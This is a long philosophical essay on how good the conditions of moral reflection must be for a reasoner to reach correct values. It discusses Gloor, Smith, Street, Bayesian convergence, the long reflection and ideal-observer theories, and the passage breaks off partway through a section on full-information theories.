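# How Benign Must the Environment Be for a Reasoner to Reach Correct Values?

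## What the question asks

Moral reflection is the effort to work out what is valuable and how one should act by thinking, arguing and learning more about the world. Anyone who does this has particular books and companions, faces particular pressures and has limited time. Philosophers disagree about how much these conditions affect the conclusions people reach, and about how good the conditions must be before anyone should trust those conclusions.

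Suppose two equally intelligent and patient people could think about ethics for a thousand years, each in the unchanged surroundings they grew up in. One lives in peace, among friends who point out her mistakes and have nothing to gain from misleading her. The other lives under a regime that fills his days with propaganda and punishes doubt. They would probably reach different views, and most people would trust hers more. That trust needs some defence, because he has a thousand years to notice that the propaganda contradicts itself, and her friends may all share a blind spot.

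### Correct by what standard

What it means for one of them to do better depends on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If realism is right, the two thinkers are looking for the same thing, like two astronomers, one under a clear sky and the other under cloud. Their surroundings affect whether they find the truth but not what it is.

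Idealising subjectivism is the view that the right values for a person are those they would hold after an idealised process of reflection. Lukas Gloor, whose essays defend moral anti-realism, calls these a person's "idealized values" in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* and defines them as what someone would value if perfectly wise and informed. On this view, the man under the regime may sincerely value obedience and still be wrong by his own standard, because he would stop valuing it if he could reflect well.

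For the subjectivist, the environment influences which values a person reaches, and a description of the ideal environment is also part of what "correct" means. Correct values are by definition whatever ideal conditions produce, so the subjectivist can't define ideal conditions as the ones that lead to correct values and must specify them some other way. A realist avoids this circularity in principle, but in practice only someone who already knew the moral truth could judge an environment by the values it produces.

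The two views also differ over disagreement. If the woman and the man reach incompatible conclusions, a realist must hold that at least one of them is mistaken. A subjectivist can allow that each is right about their own values, provided that both reflected under suitable conditions. Gloor adds that a person's idealised values may be under-defined. If small changes in how someone reflects would lead to very different convictions, there may be no single set of values that counts as theirs.

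The question hardly arises on the simplest kind of subjectivism. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, describes this as the view that one outcome is morally better than another just if you prefer it. On this view, people can be wrong about how to get what they want but hardly ever about what to want. The environment matters for realists and idealising subjectivists because both leave a gap between what a reasoner values now and what it ought to value. Gloor thinks reflection is worth deferring to on either view, because idealised values can hopefully track an objective moral reality if there is one, and still point to something the person cares about if there is none. How reasonable that hope is depends on the conditions of reflection.

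### Reflective equilibrium

Much moral philosophy uses a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. A person starts with general principles and judgments about particular cases, and revises either when they clash, until they fit together. For instance, someone may believe that one should always save the greatest number of lives, and also that a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to supply five patients with organs. These beliefs conflict, so the person might add an exception for killing to the principle, or decide that their horror at the surgeon is a prejudice. Either change will affect other beliefs, which may then need revising too.

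The method helps explain why two able thinkers can reach different conclusions. It works on the judgments a person already has, and those come largely from upbringing and company. The man under the regime could reach an equilibrium as coherent as the woman's, with each principle supported by judgments he absorbed from propaganda. He can check by reflection whether his beliefs cohere, but checking whether his starting judgments deserved any trust is much harder, and probably requires contact with people or evidence that the regime does not control.

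### Environment and strategy

Gloor divides any procedure of moral reflection into two parts. The reflection environment is what a person has to work with, including information, time, advisers and companions. It also includes pressures and threats, since these affect the person's thinking too. The reflection strategy is how the person uses that environment.

Gloor's own favourite environment is a comfortable retreat, such as a mansion by a lake in the forest, with a well-intentioned artificial adviser that knows the various schools of philosophy and tries to stay neutral among them. The guest can run experiments in virtual reality. A simulated copy of the guest might encounter the same authors in a different order, or grow up in a richer or poorer family, and write a report on what it learned. At the end, the guest tells the adviser precisely what the guest values. Gloor concedes that even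 this environment would influence the outcome. The adviser cannot do philosophy without some commitments about how to do it. The guest might also become lonely and bored after years alone, and any company that relieved this would influence the guest too.

Gloor describes a spectrum of reflection strategies from conservative to open-minded. One guest at the mansion might arrive convinced that only suffering matters morally, protect that conviction, and use the adviser to work out what follows from it. Another might try to learn as much as possible before favouring any view. Gloor holds that neither strategy is better in general and that the extremes suit very few people. A fully conservative thinker has nothing to gain from reflecting, while a fully open-minded one never reaches a conclusion, so even an open-minded strategy has to become more conservative towards the end.

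How good an environment must be therefore depends partly on the reasoner's strategy. A reasoner who is open to new views can learn from honest critics but can also be misled by propagandists. A more conservative reasoner has some protection from propagandists, but critics are also less likely to correct that reasoner's existing errors.

### Why philosophy may be more exposed than engineering

An engineer who misunderstands loads will sooner or later build a bridge that falls. It will fall whatever the engineer's teachers believed, and even if the government forbids discussion of the collapse. A mistaken theory of value may produce no such failure. A society could pursue the wrong goal for centuries, achieve it, and count the result as a success.

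Research on expertise gives this contrast some support. Theodore Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, reports that experts outperform novices in fields such as chess, meteorology and livestock judging, but generally do not in clinical psychiatry, long-term political forecasting or financial advising. Empirical studies trace the difference to direct feedback, which trainees get in the first group of fields and lack in the second. Several philosophers have concluded that philosophical expertise is doubtful too, because philosophy resembles the fields without feedback, but Bach rejects that conclusion.

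However that dispute is resolved, surroundings might matter more in ethics. When experience does not reveal a mistake, the correction has to come from other people's objections or from the reasoner's own sense that something is wrong, and a bad environment can damage both. The contrast is one of degree, though, because many moral disputes depend on facts. Forethought gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences, and experience could show one of them to be wrong. Experience cannot easily settle the questions that remain once the facts are agreed, such as whether a pleasant life built on an illusion is a good one.

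### Sufficient, necessary, and good enough

"How benign must the environment be?" can mean at least three things. It can be a question about sufficiency, which is whether some set of conditions ensures that a reasoner reaches correct values. It can be about necessity, which is whether there is a condition, perhaps freedom from threats, that no reasoner can succeed without. It can also be about tolerance, which is how far conditions can fall short of the best before the outcome changes.

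We can define sufficiency, necessity and tolerance using *p*(*e*), the probability that a given reasoner, with a given strategy, ends with correct values in environment *e*. Sufficiency means that *p*(*e*) is close to 1 in some environment we can describe. Necessity means that *p*(*e*) is close to 0 wherever a particular condition is missing. Tolerance describes how steeply *p*(*e*) falls as *e* gets worse, and whether it falls gradually or drops at a threshold. An argument for one claim gives little support to the others. For example, peace and honest critics might be sufficient even if neither is strictly necessary, just as a person can learn a language well at school but could also do so without going to school.

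Historical evidence bears mostly on whether a benign environment is necessary. Gloor mentions Jeremy Bentham, who in the late eighteenth century called for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women, and who argued for decriminalising homosexual acts in an essay he left unpublished. If Bentham was right, a person can see through those prejudices without living in a society free of them. But we judge him right by the standards of our own environment, which weakens the evidence. Bentham was also unusual, and most people may need conditions that an exceptional reasoner can do without.

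Whether good conditions will ever come about is also a separate question. Forethought asks what would happen under "reasonably good conditions" and then how likely such conditions are. Someone could be confident of a good outcome under good conditions and still doubt that the conditions will occur.

### Belief, action, and the number of reasoners

A reasoner can also reach the right view and fail to act on it. Some philosophers, called internalists, think that sincerely believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. Externalists think someone could accept a moral truth and have no motive to act on it. Forethought thinks people could fail to do what is right in either case. If internalism is true, people may avoid learning facts that would move them to act against their own interests, which could be why some dislike hearing about their duty to give to charity.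 If externalism is true, they may accept that duty and still not give.

A person's motives affect how much a better environment can achieve. Forethought imagines Alice, who helps the poor because she believes this is best. If she learned that something else was best, she might switch, or she might carry on because helping the poor was what she cared about all along. Better critics and more time would change her opinions in either case, but would change her conduct only in the first.

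Bentham's case also shows a gap between one reasoner and a civilisation, since reaching his conclusions did not make them his country's policy. A society can fail even when its members agree. Forethought describes a future in which nearly everyone holds the same moral view, but evolutionary forces determine what happens, rather than anyone's decision. A society can also succeed when only some of its members reach correct values. Forethought compares humanity to a ship's crew searching for an island, and notes that the expedition can succeed without everyone on board reaching the shore. A civilisation's success therefore depends partly on who reaches correct values and how much influence they have. Its members also make up much of one another's environment, so a decline in how people argue or treat dissenters makes reflection harder for everyone.

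### The long reflection

The best-known proposal that depends on an answer to these questions is the long reflection, associated with the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* defines it as a hypothesised period in which humanity works out how best to realise its long-term potential. A civilisation safe from catastrophe would spend a long time finding out what is valuable before committing the resources of the universe to any plan it could not undo.

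MacAskill described the idea in interviews in 2018. He started from past cases of people being confidently wrong, such as Aristotle, who was brilliant and committed to ethics but defended slavery. MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what matters, with the risk of extinction close to zero and as few decisions as possible already fixed. Ten thousand years is only a hundred-thousandth of a future that lasts a billion years. Other estimates of how long the debate would take, collected by the EA Forum Wiki, range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years, which also comes from MacAskill.

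In *The Precipice* (2020), which *What is existential security* quotes, Ord proposed a strategy for humanity in three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of permanently losing its potential is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and finally it achieves its potential. Security has to come first because even small risks add up. At a constant risk of one in a thousand per year, humanity's chance of surviving ten thousand years of reflection would be about one in 22,000.

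Critics object that reaching such safety would require many of the irreversible choices that the reflection is meant to inform. Others doubt that reflection would be a separate stage. Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that reflection might continue into the deep future and take up new questions as they arise. The list also has separate headings for corruption of the process from within and by outside bad actors. Removing the danger of extinction would not by itself prevent either kind of corruption.

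The case for waiting assumes that surroundings affect where moral reflection ends, but that they don't have to be flawless. There would be little reason to secure good surroundings before deciding if they made no difference. But if they had to be flawless, a civilisation could reflect for ten thousand years in merely good ones and become more sure of itself while remaining as mistaken as it was at the start.

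## Would perfect conditions be enough?

Suppose a civilisation created perfect conditions for reflection, with no threats or propaganda, every relevant fact available and as much time as anyone wanted. Its members might still end up disagreeing or agreeing on something false. Anyone who thinks perfect conditions are enough has to explain why neither would happen.

An undated draft, *Should we expect moral convergence?*, sorts the possible outcomes for civilisations that avoid extinction, permanent collapse and dictatorship by AI into three. Their values might converge on roughly the correct ones. They might instead converge on whichever values bring wealth, technology or a large population ("power convergence"). Or they might never converge, because their final values depend on early conditions or are basically random.

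### Convergence among fully rational agents

Michael Smith gave a well-known argument for agreement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He wanted to reconcile three beliefs that are hard to hold together: that moral claims state objective facts, that accepting them tends to motivate people, and that motives depend on desires, which differ from person to person. As Hubin explains in *Converging on values* (1999), Smith separated the desires that actually move people from those they would have if they were fully rational. His argument has roughly these steps:

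1. Something is desirable just if we would desire it for its own sake when our desires were beyond rational criticism.
2. Desires are beyond rational criticism only if the person has full information, deliberates correctly, and has general desires that fit together.
3. If two people could meet that standard and still desire different things, what is desirable would vary from person to person, and morality would not be objective.
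4. Objective moral facts therefore exist only if all fully rational agents would desire the same things.
5. All fully rational agents would desire the same things.

The last step is a prediction, which Smith supported partly by pointing out that past moral arguments have often ended in agreement. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) describes the mechanism he had in mind. When a coherent person changes her mind about what is desirable, her desires change too. As arguments improve, he thought, people will lose the convictions that no good argument supports, and their desires will change accordingly. He expected the conditions for this to improve as religion's influence declined and critical thinking got better.

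The agreement has to include every possible rational being. Smith points out that if everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident, because people in another possible world might have wanted something else instead.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith showed neither that reasons require convergence nor that convergence is likely. How likely convergence is depends largely on what people have to agree about. Some people will probably still prefer beer and others wine after any amount of reflection, but Smith can treat such tastes as part of a person's circumstances. Someone who prefers beer can agree that a good wine bar would be worth visiting if she preferred wine.

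Ideals are harder to accommodate. Sobel borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. Full convergence would require perfect reasoners to agree about which preferences are mere tastes, and then to share all their ideals, including personal ones that nobody thinks morality imposes, such as always dressing fashionably.

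Sobel also doubts that so much should depend on agreement. If even one fully rational agent dissented, Smith's original claim would imply that nobody had a reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* makes a related objection about moral facts. Because Smith's account requires unanimity, it is vulnerable to Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who may be fully rational and still have no desire to give up crime. Sobel replies that much past agreement came from force, guile, shared religion and shared moral vocabulary, so it tells us little about what argument alone would do among people who started with radically different desires.

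Smith now accepts that his defence of convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and reaches reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the total wellbeing in them, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We could say that one of them reasoned badly only if we knew which premises deserved belief. It would be circular for Smith to answer that they are the premises that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he was using convergence to show that there is any such knowledge to be had.

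Smith has since replaced this argument with one from the nature of agency. He thinks the standard for a good agent, like the standard for a good parasite, comes from the kind of thing it is. A good parasite lives well off its host, and a good agent reliably learns about the world and does what it has reason to do. Other agents can interfere with this success, and an agent acting on its present desires can damage its own ability to succeed later. Smith infers that all possible ideal agents must share at least two desires, one for everyone to have the capacities of an agent and one not to interfere with anyone's use of them.

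If this works, it secures some agreement whatever people start with, but much less than *The Moral Problem* promised. Ideal agents still have to balance the two desires, and Smith does not show that they would all give them the same weights. David Enoch also objects to theories of this type that someone might not care about being a good agent, and might be content to be a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but who does not accept the standard of agency. Telling shmagents that they fail by that standard would give them no reason to change.

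### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street thinks that perfectly coherent people could have radically different values. She holds a form of constructivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that no normative facts are independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. In Street's version, a person's reasons for action depend on what follows from that person's own judgments about reasons, once those judgments are coherent.

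Street's best-known example, which she takes from Gibbard, is the ideally coherent Caligula. This imaginary emperor wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows exactly what suffering is like for his victims, makes no errors of logic, and has no other values that conflict with this one. She accepts that he has reason to torture people, though the rest of us have just as good a reason, given our values, to stop him.

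Describing such characters in enough detail might reveal a hidden incoherence in some of them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's point that if the man's preferences change when Tuesday arrives, his earlier self will book agonising operations for Tuesdays and his later self will regret them. His life would then go badly by his own standards. Caligula avoids this conflict because he wants the same thing every day.

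Perfect surroundings would not change Caligula, since he already has every fact and argument they could provide. On Street's subjectivist view he has reached his correct values, so his *p*(*e*) is close to 1, but on a realist view that condemns cruelty he has failed completely, and his *p*(*e*) in the same environment is close to 0.

Street also uses these characters against realism. If moral truth is independent of us, and coherent beings can end up with any values at all, then believing we have found that truth is like believing we hold the winning lottery ticket. We would then probably be among the losers, along with Caligula and a man who lives to count blades of grass. *moral lottery* (2011) replies that we give every lottery ticket the same odds because we know how lotteries work, but nothing similar obliges us to give every possible moral system the same odds. We are free to think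 it far more probable that torture is wrong than that counting grass is the purpose of life.

The reply seems right, and it shows that a realist can be confident without being inconsistent. But Caligula can give the same reply. He can assign a high probability to suffering being good and say that nobody has shown he must treat all moral systems alike.

### What shared evidence can do

Probability theory gives a more exact account of when people with different starting opinions should come to agree. A Bayesian reasoner assigns each claim a probability and revises it by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. Two such reasoners can start with very different probabilities and end up with almost identical forecasts. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central result in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962).

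Let *P* and *Q* be two people's probabilities for an endless series of observations *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, which both will see. Suppose that any event with probability zero under *P* also has probability zero under *Q*. Then, with probability 1 according to *Q*:

sup*ₐ* |*P*(*a* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*) − *Q*(*a* | *x*₁, …, *xₙ*)| → 0 as *n* → ∞

Here *a* is any event in the later observations, and "sup" means the largest gap between the two forecasts. The formula says that this gap shrinks towards zero. If the two people agree on exactly which events have probability zero, both can be certain in advance that their forecasts will merge.

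For example, suppose that a coin comes up heads either three times in four or one time in four, and nobody knows which. One person gives odds of 99 to 1 that it favours heads, and another gives odds of 99 to 1 that it favours tails. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by three, and each tail divides them by three. Once heads lead tails by ten, those odds have grown by a factor of 59,049, and the person who was almost sure that the coin favoured tails now gives odds of about 596 to 1 that it favours heads.

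The two people could start with different opinions, but they needed the same evidence, the same rule for revising their opinions, and agreement about what each possibility implied for the tosses. Each also had to allow that they might be wrong. If one had been certain that the coin favoured heads and the other certain that it favoured tails, they would never have agreed, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

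Moral disagreement may be harder to resolve than the coin case because observations may not favor one moral theory over another. Under Bayes's rule, a person's new odds between two theories are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence on one theory divided by its probability on the other. Suppose a society introduces a new tax and everyone observes what happens to wages, health and crime. Utilitarians and contractualists may evaluate these results differently, but neither theory makes the results more probable than the other does. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the odds stay the same.

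The table compares this evidence with moral intuitions that both people regard as twice as likely if utilitarianism is true.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds for utilitarianism, starting at 4 to 1 | Odds for utilitarianism, starting at 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result equally likely on both theories | 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| A thousand such results | 1 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| One intuition twice as likely if utilitarianism is true | 2 | 8 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
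| Ten such intuitions, each independent of the others | 1,024 | 4,096 to 1 | 256 to 1 |

After a thousand neutral results, the two people may make identical forecasts of wages and crime while one is 80 per cent confident of utilitarianism and the other 20 per cent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that forecasts of observations will merge, so people can still disagree about theories that forecast the same observations.

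A realist therefore needs some evidence that is more likely if one moral theory is true than if another is. Intuitions about particular cases are the usual candidate. If people can perceive moral truth even dimly, they are more likely to feel that an act is wrong when it is wrong. Agreement between people who reasoned independently could count for the same reason. Direct experience could count too, if feeling intense joy or agony teaches someone that it is good or bad.

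All of this depends on a link between moral truth and people's intuitions. Someone who thinks that evolution and upbringing would have produced the same intuitions whatever the moral truth was will set the ratio at 1 again. And if two people disagree about which theory an intuition favours, shared evidence can increase their disagreement. Suppose that, for each of the ten intuitions in the table, one person sets the ratio at 2 and the other at one half. Their odds start at 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, and end at 4,096 to 1 and 1 to 4,096.

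The Bayesian model understates what discussion can do for real people. An ideal Bayesian already knows everything that follows from each theory, so a philosophical argument can't surprise them. A real utilitarian may not have noticed what the theory implies about whether a surgeon may kill one patient and use the organs to save others, and may abandon the theory once they do. A good environment would help people notice such implications. But Shinger and Shcanlon have already considered each other's arguments carefully and still disagree.

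### The case against expecting agreement

In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a general argument that even good conditions would probably not produce the agreement a great future needs. They call this agreement "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". Convergence is widespread if it includes most people with power, accurate if the view they share is correct about what makes the future good, and motivational if they want to bring about the good as such, whatever that turns out to be. If such convergence were likely, even a global dictator would probably work out what is valuable and pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed this.

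They argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, they think the correct view would probably strike most people as weird or even alien, so people who learned it might not act on it, and some would avoid learning it. They compare persuading such people to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. They also imagine someone who suspects that after countless years of reflection they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger, but who buys their partner a birthday present anyway.

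The priest lacks background knowledge, and ideal surroundings could give him centuries to acquire it. But the person with the birthday present may lack only the wish to follow their more reflective self, and more time and better advisers wouldn't help unless that wish developed along the way.

A realist can answer that the truth need not feel alien to someone who approaches it gradually. Most people already care about their own pain and that of their friends. They might come to see that a stranger's pain matters for the same reason, and then an animal's, with each step drawing on a concern they already had. A view that would repel them if they met it all at once could move them if they reached it this way. But this requires the truth to lie within reach of their present concerns, which realism doesn't guarantee. The draft on moral convergence says it would be lucky if the descendants of monkeys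 had started close enough to the correct values when the descendants of bees or lobsters would not have. The best reply to this worry, also given in the draft, is that the truth might attract rational beings as strongly as mathematics does, so that their starting point would hardly matter.

Forethought describes one way that could happen. Perhaps goodness is a property of certain experiences, and having such an experience inclines a person to believe that it is good. Anyone who explored widely enough would then find the evidence first-hand. Forethought sees some merit in this view but warns against being confident in it. The best experiences might also be so alien that people could not have them without becoming different people, in which case few would look for them.

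If realism is false, Forethought expects the gap between values and motives to shrink and disagreement to grow. Under idealising subjectivism, people mostly care about what their idealised selves would value, but different people's idealised selves may value different things. Ethics has many "free parameters", which are questions that consistency and facts don't settle. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences contain the most wellbeing and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Other people would have to decide how to trade wellbeing against any other goods. Idealisation also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give simplicity against intuition, and how far a person will let reflection move them from their present views.

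Suppose, for illustration, that a complete view of value requires answers to twenty questions, and that two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each. If the answers are independent, they have about a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all twenty. If the chance of agreeing on each question is 50 per cent, this falls to about one in a million. Agreement on all twenty is much more likely if the answers are linked, so that people who agree on a few deep questions go on to agree about the rest.

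A subjectivist might try to remove the parameters by claiming that there is one correct way to idealise. Forethought objects that people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that such objective standards exist, so it would be odd for them to reintroduce one for how everyone must reflect.

The subjectivist does better to accept the disagreement and deny that anyone has failed. On this view, each person may have reached their own correct values, and ideal surroundings could give them nothing more. Forethought's pessimism about the future also relies on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Someone whose idealised values are easier to satisfy might be happy in many different futures, and would lose little if other people set the parameters differently.

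### Wandering and pull

Forethought argues that how much people agree today is compatible with this pessimism. Nearly everyone values health, for example, but health is useful on almost any view of what matters, and Forethought expects those views to recommend different things when people can pursue them further. A life designed only for pleasure might end as undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences. Someone who thinks wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences might regard that life as impoverished.

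Forethought also compares moral reflection to a partly random walk. Two people who start in the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go. But small differences in direction matter over longer distances. Two straight paths that differ by one degree are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. On this view, people agree today because they have not yet thought for very long.

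Much depends on whether anything pulls reasoners' views together. Suppose a reasoner's view is a point on a line that moves one unit left or right at random at each step. With no pull, the view is typically 100 units from its starting point after 10,000 steps, and that distance keeps growing. Now suppose that before each step the view also moves one per cent of the way towards some fixed point. The influence of the starting position then halves about every 69 steps, and the typical distance from the fixed point levels off at about seven units. Reasoners who began a thousand units apart would end up close together, although they would never settle on exactly the same view.

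This gives the optimist a clear reply, since even a weak pull eventually outweighs random steps if it is constant. Better conditions could make the random steps smaller, for instance by correcting mistakes more quickly, but they could not create a moral truth for the reasoners to be drawn to. A steady pull would also look much the same to the reasoners whether it led to the truth or to whatever made their civilisation powerful.

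### Simulated reasoners

Researchers can study part of this question with computer models instead of real philosophers. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned Rawls's method into a program. The simulated reasoner considers a small stock of sentences, and a fixed set of arguments determines which sentences follow from others or contradict them. The reasoner starts with no theory and accepts some of the sentences, which are called its commitments.

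The program then chooses the theory that best balances fitting the current commitments with being systematic, which roughly means deriving a lot from a few principles. Next, it chooses the commitments that best balance fitting that theory with staying faithful to what the reasoner accepted at the start. It repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. Numerical weights determine how much fit, systematicity and faithfulness count.

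In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used this model to compare the results of starting from different commitments. He found that the process did not lead to a unique outcome, but reasoners tended to finish closer together than they began. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one position, but not just any position.

One reason disagreement survives in the model is that the program picks the first theory partly to fit the reasoner's starting commitments, so those commitments have an influence even if faithfulness to them is given no weight. Giving systematicity nearly all the weight could force agreement where one theory is clearly the most systematic, but reasoners would then accept that theory however badly it fitted their judgments about cases.

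These reasoners also have conditions that no human has. Nobody lies to or threatens them, they never get tired, and they follow the method without error. The model leaves out new experiences and conversation between reasoners, either of which might bring people closer to agreement. It also contains no moral truth, so it can test whether the method produces agreement but not whether that agreement would be correct.

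### What the reasoner has to bring

Perfect surroundings might well be enough for some reasoners. Someone who gives the truth at least a small probability, treats the right things as evidence for it and wants to act on what they find could start with many errors and lose them over time. Such a person is within the truth's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which reflection leads to the truth. Caligula is outside it if cruelty is wrong, and so is anyone who is certain of a false theory. Facts and objections can't help someone who doesn't count them as reasons to change, and with more time that person would only keep applying the same standards. On idealising subjectivism, how a person should reflect also depends on which way of reflecting they endorse, so their surroundings can't settle it.

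One could try to give Caligula what he lacks by changing him directly. A drug might make him feel his victims' pain as his own, and after a year on it he might be gentle and grateful for the change. But a different drug could make a gentle person cruel, and that person might be grateful too. To choose between the drugs, the environment's designer would already need to know whether kindness is better than cruelty.

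## What makes a condition benign?

A benign environment is one that does not systematically lead people away from correct values. As with the choice between the two drugs, a designer cannot apply that definition directly without already knowing which values are correct. If we could describe benign conditions without mentioning correct values, such as by calling them calm, well informed and free, the designer could build the environment first and learn about values afterwards. Several philosophers have attempted such descriptions.

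### Four specifications

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that any "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact. Firth left out moral facts because including them would have made the definition circular. The observer can also picture the consequences of every possible act as vividly as if seeing them. The observer has no interests or emotions directed at particular individuals, and so might care about children in general but could not favour their own child. The observer is also consistent and is otherwise a normal human being.

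Firth described a judge, but a planner could rate environments by how closely they make real people resemble that judge. Firth did not explain how knowledge should lead to approval or disapproval. He left that to normal human psychology, and two normal people who know all the same facts may still react differently.

Richard Brandt was more interested in how people could improve the desires they already have. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagined a person who repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, vividly and at the right moments, to see which desires survive. Someone who craves money because of a poor childhood might crave it less after picturing often enough what more of it would bring. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and excluded from it rewards, punishments, evaluative language, artificially induced moods and the prestige of other people. However,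 his method has no role for critics, and any desire that upbringing has fixed too firmly for facts to change passes, which might include a taste for cruelty acquired early enough.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls admits only "considered judgments" into reflective equilibrium. He excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. These conditions cover only the moment of judgment, not the years before it. The man who grew up under the propaganda regime might decide calmly and confidently, with nothing at stake, that dissenters belong in prison, and his judgment would probably pass Rawls's test.

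The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described a discussion that would expose this man to the dissenters. Everyone able to speak and act may take part, introduce or question any claim, and express their wishes and needs. No coercion may stop them, and only the better argument should change anyone's mind. These rules do not supply facts, so a free discussion could rest on shared ignorance. Animals and future generations must also rely on others to speak for them.

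Habermas supports his rules by pointing to what people already assume when they argue. For example, it would be odd for a group to say it had convinced itself that a law was fair by excluding everyone who objected. This is a good reason for openness among people who want to justify themselves to one another, but it has less force for a ruler who doesn't want to.

### The circularity problem

All four philosophers keep some influences and exclude others. They have to, because a person free of all influence would have no language and no convictions to reflect on. But the choice of what to exclude leads to a problem, which we can state as an argument:

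1. Any description of good conditions must separate influences that distort thinking from influences that do not.
2. To call an influence a distortion, one must either know where undistorted thought would lead or prefer some ways of thinking to others.
3. Knowing where undistorted thought would lead means already knowing which values are correct.
4. Preferring some ways of thinking, such as calm over passion, is itself a value judgment, and people with different values may reject it.
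5. Therefore no description of good conditions is neutral between all views about what is valuable.

The argument seems sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it may appear. A preference for calm does not settle whether euthanasia is wrong or animals have rights, and people on both sides of those disputes may share it. So a planner can use some value judgments without deciding all the others in advance. The damage from choosing a standard depends on how much that standard affects the questions people are trying to answer.

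Some hard cases show where the standards matter. The table applies each specification to four influences and asks whether it permits them.

| Influence | Firth | Brandt | Rawls | Habermas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | No, if it is for one particular person | Yes, if it comes from facing the facts | No, while the person is upset | Yes, as something to express and discuss |
| Religious experience | Only if it reveals a fact | No, if fasting or chanting induced it | Yes, once the person is calm | Yes, but others may question it |
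| A drug that increases empathy | Yes, if it only improves imagination | No, because it induces a mood | Yes, if the person judges calmly | Probably, if the person takes it freely |
| A charismatic teacher who is right | The observer would not need one | No, if prestige does the persuading | Yes | Only as far as the arguments persuade |

A father might decide after his daughter's death that his career was worthless. Grief can narrow a person's attention, and he may think differently in a year. But he may also have learned from his grief how much she mattered. He would know about her death at either time, so he can't use that fact to determine which judgment is distorted. *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (2010) rejects the usual preference for calm, arguing that an ideal moral reaction must come from a passionate being, because passion motivates people to act and keeps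 moral decisions within human grasp.

Religious experience raises a different difficulty, because classifying a condition as a help or a hindrance can require knowing what exists as well as what matters. Suppose a woman fasts alone in the desert and hears God tell her to give away her wealth. If God spoke to her, the fast may have removed distractions, but if there is no God, hunger may have produced an illusion. Firth's observer would know which happened, but no actual planner can claim to know without taking a side on whether God exists.

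The drug might make people better at judging what others feel, or it might make them care more about those feelings. We can test the first effect by comparing their guesses with what the others report, but no such test shows whether caring more is an improvement. This distinction would help the designer only if one effect can occur without the other, and perhaps nobody can fully grasp another person's pain without being moved by it.

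The teacher's students reach correct views because they love his voice, and they would have followed a mistaken teacher just as readily. A condition is benign only if it does not *systematically* mislead, so we should judge this kind of influence by what it would do across the teachers students are likely to meet. We can do that without first deciding whether this teacher is right.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the test is incomplete. People would have loved a different home town if they had grown up there, and few would call that love a distortion. Other influences are hard to classify even though their effects depend heavily on their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may call this change brainwashing, but would call it insight after reading the book.

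### Could anyone be fully informed?

Adding true information might seem an indisputable improvement to a reasoner's conditions. Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) opens with a thirsty person who no longer wants a drink after learning that it is poison. Full-information theories generalise from such cases and hold that what is good for you is what you would want if you fully understood and imagined all the lives you might lead. In Peter Railton's version, which Shemmer discusses in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), your good is what your fully informed self would want you to want in your actual situation.

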